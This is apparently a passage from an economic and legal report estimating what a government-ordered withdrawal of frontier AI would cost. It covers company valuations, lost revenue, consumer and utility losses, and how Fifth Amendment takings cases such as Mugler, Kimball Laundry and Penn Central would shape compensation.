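The Azure and Nvidia rows needed extra assumptions. For Azure, the table assumes the same 38% operating margin as the other two cloud businesses combined. Nvidia's revenue and gross margin for the October quarter imply $346 billion of gross profit a year. The table assumes that running costs and tax take a quarter of that, and that data centers produce 92% of the rest. That was their share of Nvidia's revenue early in 2026, according to figures in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* by Wang and Chen (2026).

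AI accounts for only part of the cloud businesses. Their combined revenue rose 56% in a year. If revenue would have grown 15% without AI, the extra growth is about a quarter of their current revenue. This estimate leaves out AI customers who arrived more than a year ago, so the total below uses a range of a quarter to a half for AI's share.

Meta sells little AI directly but uses it to choose advertisements. 王 reports that Meta's revenue rose 26%. If revenue would have grown 10% without AI, the extra sales add about $9 billion a year in after-tax profit at Meta's usual margin and are worth $140 billion to $230 billion.

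| AI business value ($bn) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,250 | 1,930 |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| SpaceX's AI business | 210 | 1,050 |
| Cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 500 | 1,660 |
| Meta's AI-related advertising | 140 | 230 |
| Nvidia's data-center business | 3,590 | 5,980 |
| Total | 6,940 | 12,100 |

Scenario C, in which the government buys out all AI-related business value, would therefore cost roughly $7 trillion to $12 trillion. The true range is wider. The total leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave, Broadcom, AMD, TSMC, the memory makers and every smaller AI company, and it doesn't deduct what buildings and other assets could still be sold for. Half of the total comes from Nvidia, whose profits depend on customers continuing to buy more chips each year.

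The total should not be added to the estimate for scenario B, because the value of the cloud businesses already includes their data centers. But the estimates for scenarios A and B so far cover only equipment, stock and orders. Anthropic and OpenAI would also lose nearly all their business in those scenarios, which adds between $2.5 trillion and $3.2 trillion to each estimate. This is not a double count, because each AI company's value is what remains after paying rent.

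### How far to trust the prices

On October 29, 2026, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, the largest one-day fall in the company's history. Shareholders lost about $500 billion, more than the highest estimate of the value of the equipment and buildings that scenario A would strand. The fall doesn't prove that either day's price was wrong. In the formula above, lowering long-run growth from 6% to 5.4% reduces a company's value by 13%, and a disappointing quarter for search could easily have lowered investors' growth forecasts by that much. But nobody can forecast growth decades ahead to within half a percentage point, so an error of several hundred billion dollars in the price of a company this size wouldn't be surprising.

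Anthropic's price has been even less stable. In the summer, investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, 2026). According to Parekh, expectations then fell to about $1 trillion, before the company set a range of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion and sold above it. The shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and reached $123.18 on December 3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). On 18.09 billion shares, that is a difference of about $890 billion in less than two weeks, so compensation at the market price would depend heavily on which date the law used.

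Few of these shares trade. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's listing, about 8% of those outstanding. SpaceX sold shares worth about 5% of its value in June, and OpenAI's November investors bought less than 1% of the company. The owners of the remaining shares have not shown what price they would accept.

A small supply of shares can push the price up. Wang and Chen describe a long-standing theory that optimists set an asset's price when pessimists have no good way to bet against it, and betting against a share usually requires borrowing one. Funds that track MSCI's share indexes also had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days of its listing, whatever they thought of the price, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). But founders and employees who have held their shares for years may think they are worth more than the market price.

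### Evidence for and against a bubble

Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits cannot justify, and that owners accept because they hope to sell to someone else for more. To look for one, an analyst estimates what an asset's future profits are worth and compares the result with its price:

residual exuberance = ln(price) − ln(estimated value)

Tech Times reports that the research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, while the offer price valued it at $1.77 trillion. The residual is ln(1.77) − ln(0.78) = 0.82, so buyers paid 2.3 times Morningstar's estimate. A high residual can also mean the estimate is too low, perhaps because it omits a business the company hasn't started yet. Wang and Chen therefore treat a high residual as evidence of a bubble only if it persists and grows, and if prices are accelerating, sentiment is extreme and revenue is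 weak.

They cite fast revenue growth, adoption by businesses and some measured gains in productivity as evidence against a general bubble. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in a single quarter. Their evidence for a bubble is that spending on equipment has grown faster than revenue in some parts of the industry, that a few companies account for most of the private valuations, and that investors are paying for productivity gains before those gains produce cash. They conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in private model developers, speculative data centers and application companies with thin profits, and the least in large listed suppliers.

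This would make the estimate for Nvidia more reliable than the one for OpenAI, but a collapse in the value of AI companies would also reduce Nvidia's sales to them. Wang and Chen wrote in May 2026, before the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 13% from its October peak. They review existing evidence and propose tests, so their study cannot show how much of any one price is a bubble.

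Prices aren't necessarily too high even if a crash is likely. Wang and Chen cite research showing that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely without lowering average returns. A price can therefore be a fair average of a possible large gain and a possible large loss. If a withdrawal came before a crash, today's owners would lose the bubble part of the price, but later buyers would be spared the same loss. An estimate of current owners' losses should therefore include the bubble part, but a total for the whole economy should leave it out.

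### Why a company is worth more than its equipment

Anthropic's enterprise value in December 2026 was well above the $1.02 trillion to $1.16 trillion estimated for all AI data centers outside China. Data centers earn rent, and competition among them limits how much they can charge. An AI company keeps whatever customers pay beyond its rent and other costs. If its models are better than anyone else's, that margin can grow very large without the company buying any chips.

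Little of Anthropic's value lies in the models it already has. Zhang and colleagues found that developers keep a model version on sale for a median of 16 months. If Anthropic's current models kept earning revenue at the third-quarter rate for that long, at a 44% gross margin, they would bring in about $40 billion of gross profit, or 2% of the company's enterprise value. Nearly all the rest depends on models that don't exist yet, and therefore on the people, methods and computing that would produce them.

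After a withdrawal, the employees would keep their skills but could no longer use them for the same purpose. The company doesn't own those skills, so it couldn't sell them. The options and restricted stock units in the share table, worth up to $343 billion at the December price, would become nearly worthless. Some of that is pay for past work and some is for future work. Employees who found equally good jobs would lose only the pay for past work. But salaries for AI researchers would probably fall with the industry, and some employees might move to laboratories abroad that the order didn't cover.

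Software would keep some value. Programs for managing large groups of computers, cleaning data or finding security flaws can work without a frontier model, and another company might buy them. Products built around Claude or ChatGPT would have to run on a weaker model that the order still allowed, which customers could get from many suppliers.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have a lawful salvage value of about zero. A foreign company might pay a great deal for them, but they are files that anyone with the right hardware can copy and run, so selling them would spread the danger that the order was meant to remove. Someone would also have to pay to guard or destroy them. Stored weights would keep little commercial value if the ban later ended, because models go out of date quickly, although they would age more slowly if the order had stopped rivals too.

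Cash would be the largest asset left. Anthropic has $249 billion in cash but owes at least $276 billion under contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Its shareholders would receive nothing if courts enforced those contracts in full, but would keep most of the cash if a court or the government canceled them.

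## Estimating lost revenue and the losses of customers and suppliers

Share prices and construction costs measure what the owners of AI would lose. A withdrawal would also hurt the software companies that build on AI models, the businesses and people who use them, and the utilities, builders and local governments that depend on data centers. Most of these losses have no market price. An analyst has to start from a yearly figure, such as sales or taxes, and estimate how long that money would take to replace.

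### Revenue at risk

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. OpenAI took in $10.0 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), a rate of $40 billion a year, but its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the higher figure had not grown in two months and was about 20% below what the company had expected. Companies annualize revenue by scaling up their revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini which period it uses. An estimate should use the same period for every company.

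Cloud revenue is larger, but much of it has nothing to do with AI. The cloud figures below come from 王.

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Yearly rate ($bn) | AI part of yearly rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | 68 | 68 |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | 40 | 40 |
| Amazon's AWS | 46.0 | 184 | |
| Microsoft's Azure | 33.2 | 133 | |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 123 | |
| The three cloud businesses together | 109.9 | 440 | 110–220 |

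The last figure assumes that AI accounts for a quarter to a half of the cloud businesses' revenue, as the valuation of those businesses did. The cloud companies don't publish this split. In January 2026, three Bank of Italy economists thought that conventional services such as web hosting and databases probably still brought in most of the revenue (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Cloud revenue has grown quickly since then, so the AI share may now be higher. Some of Google Cloud's growth also came from selling its own AI chips to other companies, and revenue from a chip sale doesn't recur each year.

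The AI companies' revenue overlaps with the cloud companies', because much of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute goes to cloud companies. For scenario A, a reasonable starting point is the $108 billion to $118 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI take in. The estimate should also include what Google and Meta earn from their frontier models, which neither company discloses.

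### From a yearly flow to a single loss

Lost revenue overstates an AI company's loss, as it did for oil and gas sites, because some costs stop when sales stop. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. If it could have avoided all its costs by closing for that quarter, it would have saved money.

Few companies can escape all their costs at once. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses in the same quarter at $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it spent $9.9 billion on compute, $5.0 billion of that under short-term commitments. If Anthropic could quickly end every cost except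 its longer compute contracts, it would avoid $10.6 billion a quarter, leaving out the donation charge. It would lose $6.4 billion a quarter, or about $25 billion a year, which is a little over a third of its revenue. Most of the $25 billion is rent already included in the estimate for data centers.

For customers and suppliers, the loss lasts until they find a substitute:

loss = sum over the years until recovery of (revenue − avoidable cost) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

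A hypothetical software company sells a contract-checking tool that runs on a frontier model. Its customers pay $100 million a year. Each year it pays $40 million for the model and $20 million for other things it can stop buying, so withdrawing the model costs it $40 million a year until it can rebuild the tool on a model that the order allows. The discount rate is 10%.

| How the company recovers | Loss in today's money ($ million) |
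|---|---|
| Fully, after one year | 36 |
| Fully, after four years | 127 |
| A quarter of its business back each year, over four years | 83 |

Four years of revenue at $100 million a year would have given $400 million, more than three times the highest figure here. Even the lower figures may overstate the loss to the economy. If the customers go back to paying lawyers to check contracts, the lawyers gain part of what the software company loses.

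The calculation also needs a forecast of revenue if AI is not withdrawn. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow 40% in each of the next two years, which would nearly double them. But competition is also pushing AI prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A software company's sales might therefore have fallen even without a withdrawal.

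### Businesses that use AI

AI use is widespread but still light. Federal Reserve economists found in mid-2026 that most American companies used AI lightly or not at all, although use was growing fast (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). In late 2025, 56% of American adults used generative AI, up from 48% early that year. Estimates of the share of working hours in which people use it range from 1% to 7%.

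The loss to a business is the extra cost of doing the same work without AI, minus what it no longer pays for AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI's help. A call center with 100 such agents would need 15 more to do the same work without it. If each agent costs $50,000 a year and the AI costs $150,000 a year, the call center would lose $600,000 a year. The loss would continue after the call center hired the new agents, because it comes from their pay. A permitted model that helped the agents nearly as much would end most of the loss.

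This is hard to scale up to the whole economy because the US national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Productivity statistics suggest that the total was small until recently. One measure, which adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked, grew only 0.07% in the year to March 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. That is about $24 billion of output. The figure is only a rough guide to AI's contribution because other changes could have hidden a larger gain, and Anthropic's revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter of 2026.

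*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates a different effect, the extra spending that the boom has brought. Furman, an economist, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the growth in data-center investment since mid-2024, and found that this investment had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or $100 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. The effect was small relative to the investment because about three-quarters of the money went on imports. Including the extra spending by shareholders as AI share prices rose brought the effect to 0.6%.

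Furman's simulation implies that if construction and the gains in share prices both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. But it models the end of a boom, in which companies could keep using the AI they already have. It also leaves out productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, a companion page, he warns that the model handles supply chains and the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock. An emergency withdrawal would strain both supply chains and the financial system.

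### What people would want in return for giving up AI

Most people pay nothing for AI, so revenue is a poor measure of what they would lose. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate a demand curve.

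Users wanted an average of $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. An update by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average per user had fallen slightly since March, but new users more than made up for it.

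In today's money, users would lose $166 billion if finding an equally good substitute took one year, and $694 billion if it took five. Even the lower figure is close to the lowest estimate for the equipment and buildings that scenario A would strand.

The survey and the calculation make the total too low in several ways. The user count covers only people aged 18 to 64, and the calculation caps every answer at $500, although 12% of people turned that offer down. Going without AI for a year may also cost more than twelve times as much as going without it for a month. On the other hand, the answers may be too high because nobody had to act on them, and because people who take online surveys may be keener on AI than most.

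The total for scenario A is probably too high because people were asked about giving up every AI tool, while the order would leave smaller models and downloadable ones available. The average user already had 2.6 AI products, and people valued AI about equally whichever product they used, which suggests they could switch fairly easily, at least between products of similar quality. If the permitted models gave users half the benefit from the first day, the annual loss would be halved, but it could continue for as long as those models stayed behind.

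An analyst can't estimate the benefit to businesses by assuming the same ratio of benefit to revenue as for consumers. The $172 billion benefit to consumers is about twelve times what consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies in 2025. Applying that ratio to Anthropic's yearly revenue, much of which comes from businesses, would give a benefit of more than $800 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. Some of those customers are abroad, but a gain that large would still be hard to reconcile with the productivity statistics.

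### Utilities, builders and local governments

A utility may build a power plant or a line for a data center and expect to recover the cost over decades. Suppose a line cost $500 million and the data center was to pay $50 million a year for 40 years. If the data center closes and another large customer takes over the line three years later, the missing payments are worth $124 million today. If no other customer ever takes it over, they are worth $489 million. If 200,000 households had to cover the $50 million a year, each would pay $250 more a year, unless a contract or an exit fee made the data center's owner pay instead.

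The regions with the most data centers have the most to lose. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and contracts already signed could raise that to 31% by 2034, according to Marciniak. Many belong to American companies, which a US order would bind abroad as well as at home. In Virginia, electricity demand could double within ten years, mostly because of data centers, according to a forecast for the state legislature. Data centers there were paying their full share of costs when the forecast was published, but that would not protect other customers if the data centers closed before paying for the new plants and power lines. Both places also have data centers that do ordinary work such as storage and streaming, which scenario A would leave running.

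Builders would lose the profit on canceled work until they found other work. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that about a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on real estate and power infrastructure. Furman puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, and a third of that would be $280 billion. If builders keep 5% of that as profit, they would lose $13 billion if replacing all the work took one year and $35 billion if it took three. Their workers would lose more than that if they stayed unemployed for long.

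It is uncertain how quickly other work would appear. Furman reports that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year, with factories down 22%. The AI boom may have contributed to this decline by keeping interest rates high. If so, lower rates after a withdrawal would revive some projects. But in the last comparable bust, investment by listed American telecommunications companies fell from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. Internet companies later used much of the fiber-optic cable left behind, whereas a permanent ban would rule out the main use of an AI data center.

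Local governments tax data centers in different ways, so an analyst has to start from each county's accounts. Where a county taxes equipment at its market value, the earlier salvage estimates can be used for a rough first estimate of the lost revenue. Chips that keep a quarter to half of their value in scenario A would bring in half to three-quarters less tax, and in scenario B they would bring in none. The county would save what it spends on services for the site, but it would still have to repay any money it borrowed for schools or roads in expectation of those taxes. Some places would also lose voluntary payments. Amazon, for example, promised in October 2026 to invest more than $1 billion over five years in the communities around its data centers.

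### Which losses to add

An analyst should not add lost revenue to lost company value, which already includes it. Users' losses are additional because they are the value people get from AI beyond the price they pay. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her, withdrawing it costs her $30 a month, because she keeps the $20. The company loses $20 a month minus whatever it no longer spends on serving her. The survey answers also exclude the subscription fee, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains, because someone who gives up AI for a month saves that fee.

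| Loss | Add to the value of AI companies and data centers? |
|---|---|
| AI companies' and cloud companies' lost revenue | No, their value already includes it |
| Profits of software companies that build on AI | Yes, unless the estimate already includes the company |
| Extra costs of businesses that use AI | Yes |
| Consumers' loss beyond the price they pay | Yes |
| Utilities' plants and lines | Yes, but not power equipment that the data center owns |
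| Builders' profits on canceled work | Yes |
| Local taxes, minus services no longer needed | Yes, because owners' profits are what remains after tax |
| The fall in GDP | No, it overlaps with most of the other rows |

Some of the additional losses overlap. Nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI at work, and some of them probably wanted compensation partly because AI makes their jobs easier. Their employers may count the same help as lower staff costs. Similarly, if a utility recovers missing payments by raising its customers' bills, an estimate should include either the missing payments or the higher bills, not both. Whether the law would compensate any of these groups is a separate question.

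### Reliance and adaptation

People come to rely more on AI as they stop maintaining other ways of doing the work. A call center that has used AI for three years may have let its most experienced agents go, and its newer agents may never have worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median value of about 50 cents a month in a small survey in December 2024, compared with about $11 in March 2026.

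This growth increases both the yearly loss and the recovery time, and the two effects multiply. If the software company's yearly loss doubled to $80 million and its recovery took two years instead of one, its total loss would rise from $36 million to $139 million, nearly four times as much. The same order would therefore cost users more in 2028 than in 2026, even if the number of users stayed the same.

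People would also adapt, and an estimate that leaves this out will be too high. The easiest sign to spot is a total that equals one year's loss multiplied by a round number of years. Another is an assumption that customers go without AI when the order would still let them use a weaker model. Fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI used open models in March 2026, according to polling that Carollo and colleagues cite, but perhaps only because they had better models to choose from. Other signs are assumptions that laid-off workers never find jobs, that idle power lines never get new customers, or that a company keeps paying for a service it can no longer use.

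The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone adapts at once. Millions of customers would look for substitutes in the same week, and the companies offering substitutes would need time to add capacity, even with plenty of idle chips to rent. Hospitals, banks and government offices would have to test a replacement before trusting it with important work. An analyst can check for both mistakes by asking a sample of large customers how long they would need to switch and what they would do in the meantime.

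## Turning the losses into a compensation bill

The government's payment to the owners is a different sum from their losses. American governments have shut breweries and gold mines without paying the owners anything, yet the Supreme Court once ruled that the Army owed a laundry for the use of its customer list. The bill for an AI withdrawal could range from nothing to more than ten trillion dollars. The choice of legal rule affects it much more than uncertainty about how long chips last.

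### Four ways to pay for one server

The compensation base is the rule for what the government pays. The hypothetical server from earlier had a book value of $300,000, would have sold for $373,000 if AI continued, and was worth $99,000 after the order. Suppose its owner had also hoped to raise the rent and earn $200,000 a year from it, while a buyer would have expected only $150,000.

| Compensation base | Calculation | Payment |
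|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $0 |
| Unrecovered cost | 300,000 − 99,000 | $201,000 |
| Market value | 373,000 − 99,000 | $274,000 |
| Lost profits | 497,000 − 99,000 | $398,000 |

A market price already includes the profits that buyers expect, so a government that paid both market value and lost profits would pay for those profits twice. Market value relies on buyers' forecasts, while lost profits rely on the owner's forecast, as far as the owner can prove it. An owner who expects high profits gets more under lost profits if the evidence is good, but may get far less if the company has no record of profit.

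### Closing a business without paying

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". It covers every kind of property, including intangible property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*. Most disputes are about whether the government has "taken" anything.

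Peter Mugler spent $10,000 on a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877. Four years later, Kansas banned the making of beer. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), both sides accepted that the brewery was worth $10,000 for brewing and at most $2,500 for anything else. Kansas didn't compensate Mugler for the loss of at least $7,500, and the Court held that it didn't have to, because he still owned the building and could sell it or use it lawfully. Brewing had been legal when he built the brewery, but the Court held that Kansas had never promised to keep it legal.

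Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars carrying a fungus that didn't harm the cedars but ruined apple orchards up to two miles away. The owners got $100 toward the cost of felling and could keep the wood, but received nothing for the standing trees. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), reasoning that the state had to sacrifice either cedars or apples, and that apples mattered more to the public. A government that followed this example would pay to dismantle AI data centers but not for the data centers themselves.

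In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, though they posed no danger, so that miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The order lasted until June 1945. Six mining companies sued for compensation and won in a lower court, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing, because it had never occupied or used the mines and because temporary restrictions were minor compared with the other sacrifices of war.

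These rulings make a bill of zero a real possibility for scenario A, which bans one use of the chips and leaves the owners free to find another. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, lists many more situations in which courts refuse compensation, including emergencies and some national security activities. Zero is not certain, though, because the gold mine ruling relied partly on wartime conditions and on the closure being temporary, while the scenarios assume a permanent ban. The article also finds that the current Supreme Court increasingly sides with owners.

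The bill also depends on whether the government takes ownership of the companies or closes them. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI hand half of their shares to a public fund. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that this would violate the Takings Clause, and *Wind of change*, in the newsletter Better Than Random, put the cost of buying the shares at over $1 trillion. So a government might have to pay that much to own half of the three companies, but nothing to close them down.

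### Partial losses and ordered destruction

Many laws remove only part of a property's value. New York City's landmarks law stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Trans. Co. v. New York City* (1978), the majority said it had no set formula for such cases and weighed several factors:

- how much the rule costs the owner
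- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had invested
- what kind of action the government took, since a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a general program that shifts costs and benefits around

The owner lost, partly because the station could still earn a reasonable return. The Court measured the loss against the whole site and refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property that the city had taken in full.

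That rule would favor the government against the largest technology companies. Alphabet has about a quarter of the world's AI chips. If it bore a quarter of the highest estimate for the equipment and buildings stranded in scenario A, it would lose $109 billion, or 3% of its market value in October 2026. Mugler received no compensation for a 75% loss. Alphabet's lawyers would therefore ask a court to treat each data center as a separate property. Anthropic and OpenAI would not need that argument, because a ban would end nearly all of their business.

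The owners' claim is weakest on what investors could expect. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a model called Fable after the government acted against it. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) concluded that Washington held the "off switch" for every American AI system. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November could have read about this beforehand. Owners could answer that the company was soon worth far more than before, so investors clearly did not expect a permanent ban.

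A separate rule requires payment when a regulation removes all economic use of a property. It is unclear whether this rule protects AI models. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that companies protect model weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as property in 1984. But when tobacco companies challenged a law that made them disclose their formulas, two judges who ruled for them disagreed about the rule. One applied it, and the other thought it covered only land.

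Ordering owners to destroy something may cost the government more than forbidding them to use it. In 2018, federal regulators classed bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to surrender or destroy them. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit ruled against owners because an older statute against machine guns had always limited their right to keep the devices. But in May 2025, according to the law blog Inverse Condemnation (2025), another court allowed owners who had destroyed theirs to plead a physical taking. Scenario B, which retires the chips, is closer to the bump stock cases than scenario A. No comparable older statute limits the right to own an AI chip.

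A withdrawal order should also tell owners how to claim compensation. Musser points out that the court in the tobacco case struck down the whole disclosure law because it offered no way to get compensation, while the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes over trade secrets to arbitration first. In an emergency, the government would lose more from a judge suspending the order than from paying some claims.

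### Measuring market value and business value

If a court finds a taking, it normally awards market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. Listed shares and common chips have market prices that the court can use. Valuing a business is harder, because the court must decide whether the government owes anything beyond the price of the buildings and machines.

In November 1942, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, kept most of its 180 employees and washed soldiers' clothes there for over three years. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the plant, but nothing for the lost customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back so that a lower court could put a value on those customers. When the government takes only a building, it does not owe for the business,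 because the owner can usually move the business elsewhere. But the laundry could not sensibly open a second plant while it waited for the Army to leave.

Frontier AI companies would have a stronger claim to compensation because they could not move elsewhere in America. The majority in *Kimball Laundry* based compensation on what the owner had lost, regardless of what the government had gained. Four justices dissented, arguing that the Army should not have to pay for the laundry's customers because it had no use for them. Under the majority's test, a government that closed Anthropic and used none of it could still owe the value of the whole business. However, the majority also said that owners must bear losses from ordinary public-safety regulation themselves, so its method applies only if a court has already decided that the ban is a taking.

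The Court suggested a way to estimate business value from earnings:

business value = (yearly profit − normal return on buildings and equipment) ÷ discount rate

The laundry had earned about $39,400 a year. Its owners valued its physical property at $650,000. If a normal return was 6%, the property accounted for $39,000 of the profit, which left almost nothing over. One of the government's experts valued the property at only $455,000. A 6% return on that is $27,300, which leaves $12,100 of extra profit a year, worth $121,000 at a 10% discount rate. So each side's valuation of the property supported the other side's argument about what the customers were worth. AI companies rent most of their equipment, so nearly all of any profit they could prove would count as business value.

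An unprofitable company can still have business value under this ruling, but it needs "solid evidence" that a buyer would have paid for it. Without that evidence, the award for the business is zero. A share price from a busy market is probably the best evidence an AI company could offer. The Court also excluded value that an owner could not transfer, and the government could argue that much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, whom it does not own and so cannot transfer.

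Customers and utilities would probably get nothing under the Takings Clause. Courts usually don't require the government to pay for knock-on losses, such as the cost of moving a business. The compensation bill therefore excludes the $166 billion or more that consumers would lose, unless Congress adds it.

Foreign investors covered by an investment treaty may have another route, because these treaties let investors from one country bring claims against the government of another before an arbitration panel. The model treaty that the United States adopted in 2012 sets compensation at the property's market value just before the government took it, ignoring any change that occurred because people already knew of the plan. Panels often value a business with a record of profits by its expected future profits, discounted to present value, and a business without one by the money invested in it. Under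 the model treaty, fair regulation to protect public safety rarely counts as a taking, so foreign owners would face much the same first hurdle as American ones.

### The date that sets the price

If courts valued AI companies on the day of the order, fear of a ban would already have lowered their share prices and removed much of the bill. How far prices fall depends on what investors expect the government to pay:

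price = (1 − *p*) × value without a ban + *p* × *c* × price

Here *p* is the chance of a ban and *c* is the share of the last market price that investors expect to receive. Solving for the price gives value × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *pc*). The table applies this formula to Anthropic and OpenAI, using the higher estimate of $3,180 billion for the two together.

| Chance of a ban | Price if investors expect no payment ($bn) | If they expect half | If they expect full payment |
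|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,540 | 2,830 | 3,180 |
| 50% | 1,590 | 2,120 | 3,180 |
| 90% | 320 | 580 | 3,180 |

If investors thought a ban was 90% likely and expected no compensation, a government that then surprised them by paying the market price would pay only a tenth of the original value. But if they trusted a promise of full payment, the price would not fall, since they would receive the same amount with or without a ban. Once a ban is certain, a promise to pay the market price no longer determines that price, because any price is consistent with it and buyers can only guess what other buyers will pay. Basing compensation on the price at a fixed date avoids that problem.

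Fear of an order may already have lowered prices in late 2026. If investors saw a 10% chance of a ban without compensation, the two companies would have been worth about $350 billion more if that threat had not existed.

American courts have a rule for price changes caused by the government's own plans, though it comes from cases where those plans raised prices. In the 1930s, the government planned a dam in California that would flood a railroad. Land along a probable new route for the tracks became a settlement called Boomtown, and prices rose. When the government took some of the land in December 1938, the owners asked for its full market value on that date. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, holding that owners could not gain from speculation about what the government would have to pay. It excluded any increase that the project had caused since August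 1937, when the government committed itself to the project. But if the government later decides to take land outside the original plan, the owner keeps the increase, a distinction the Court repeated in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970).

The same reasoning should protect AI owners from a fall in value that the government caused. The Court in *United States v. Miller* said that compensation should leave an owner as well off as if the government had not taken the property. But it excluded the dam's effect on land prices only from August 1937, although Army engineers had recommended federal money for the dam in April 1934 and the president had approved it in December 1935. The late date let landowners keep the earlier gains, but under the same rule AI shareholders would bear any fall during months of hearings and leaks before the government formally committed itself.

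Courts would also have to separate losses caused by the expected ban from losses caused by fear of the technology. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion until its model helps cause a serious accident. Customers leave, and its value falls to $60 billion. Reports of a coming ban then cut it to $20 billion. The rule would disregard the fall caused by the ban but not the one caused by the accident, so the company should get $60 billion. In practice the two kinds of news would arrive together, and each side would hire economists to argue over how much of the loss each had caused.

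### If it is too dangerous to sell, what is it worth?

A government could accept that it owes market value and still argue for a low price. A buyer pays for future income. If a system is so dangerous that any responsible government would ban it, the lawful part of that income may be small, and a well-informed buyer would pay little for the system. *Mugler* supports this argument, since the Court said owners hold all property on the understanding that they will not use it to harm the public.

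AI companies are also expensive partly because their owners do not expect to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, having to pay for it would reduce the company's value by $100 billion. If the chance were 1%, the reduction would be $1 trillion, more than half of Anthropic's enterprise value in December. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure. But a government that ordered an emergency withdrawal would presumably think the risk was high enough to affect the company's value.

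Owners would reply that they invested lawfully and in public, while the government bought their products and approved their share sales, and that only some uses are dangerous. A model that might help someone build a weapon is used mostly to answer customers and write software. Under *Reynolds*, courts should consider all the economic uses available when the government takes a property, and most of what AI companies sell is for harmless uses. Justice Rehnquist, who wanted to compensate the owners of Grand Central, accepted in his *Penn Central* dissent that the government can stop dangerous uses without compensation, but he contrasted this with rules that reach beyond a narrow set of harmful uses.

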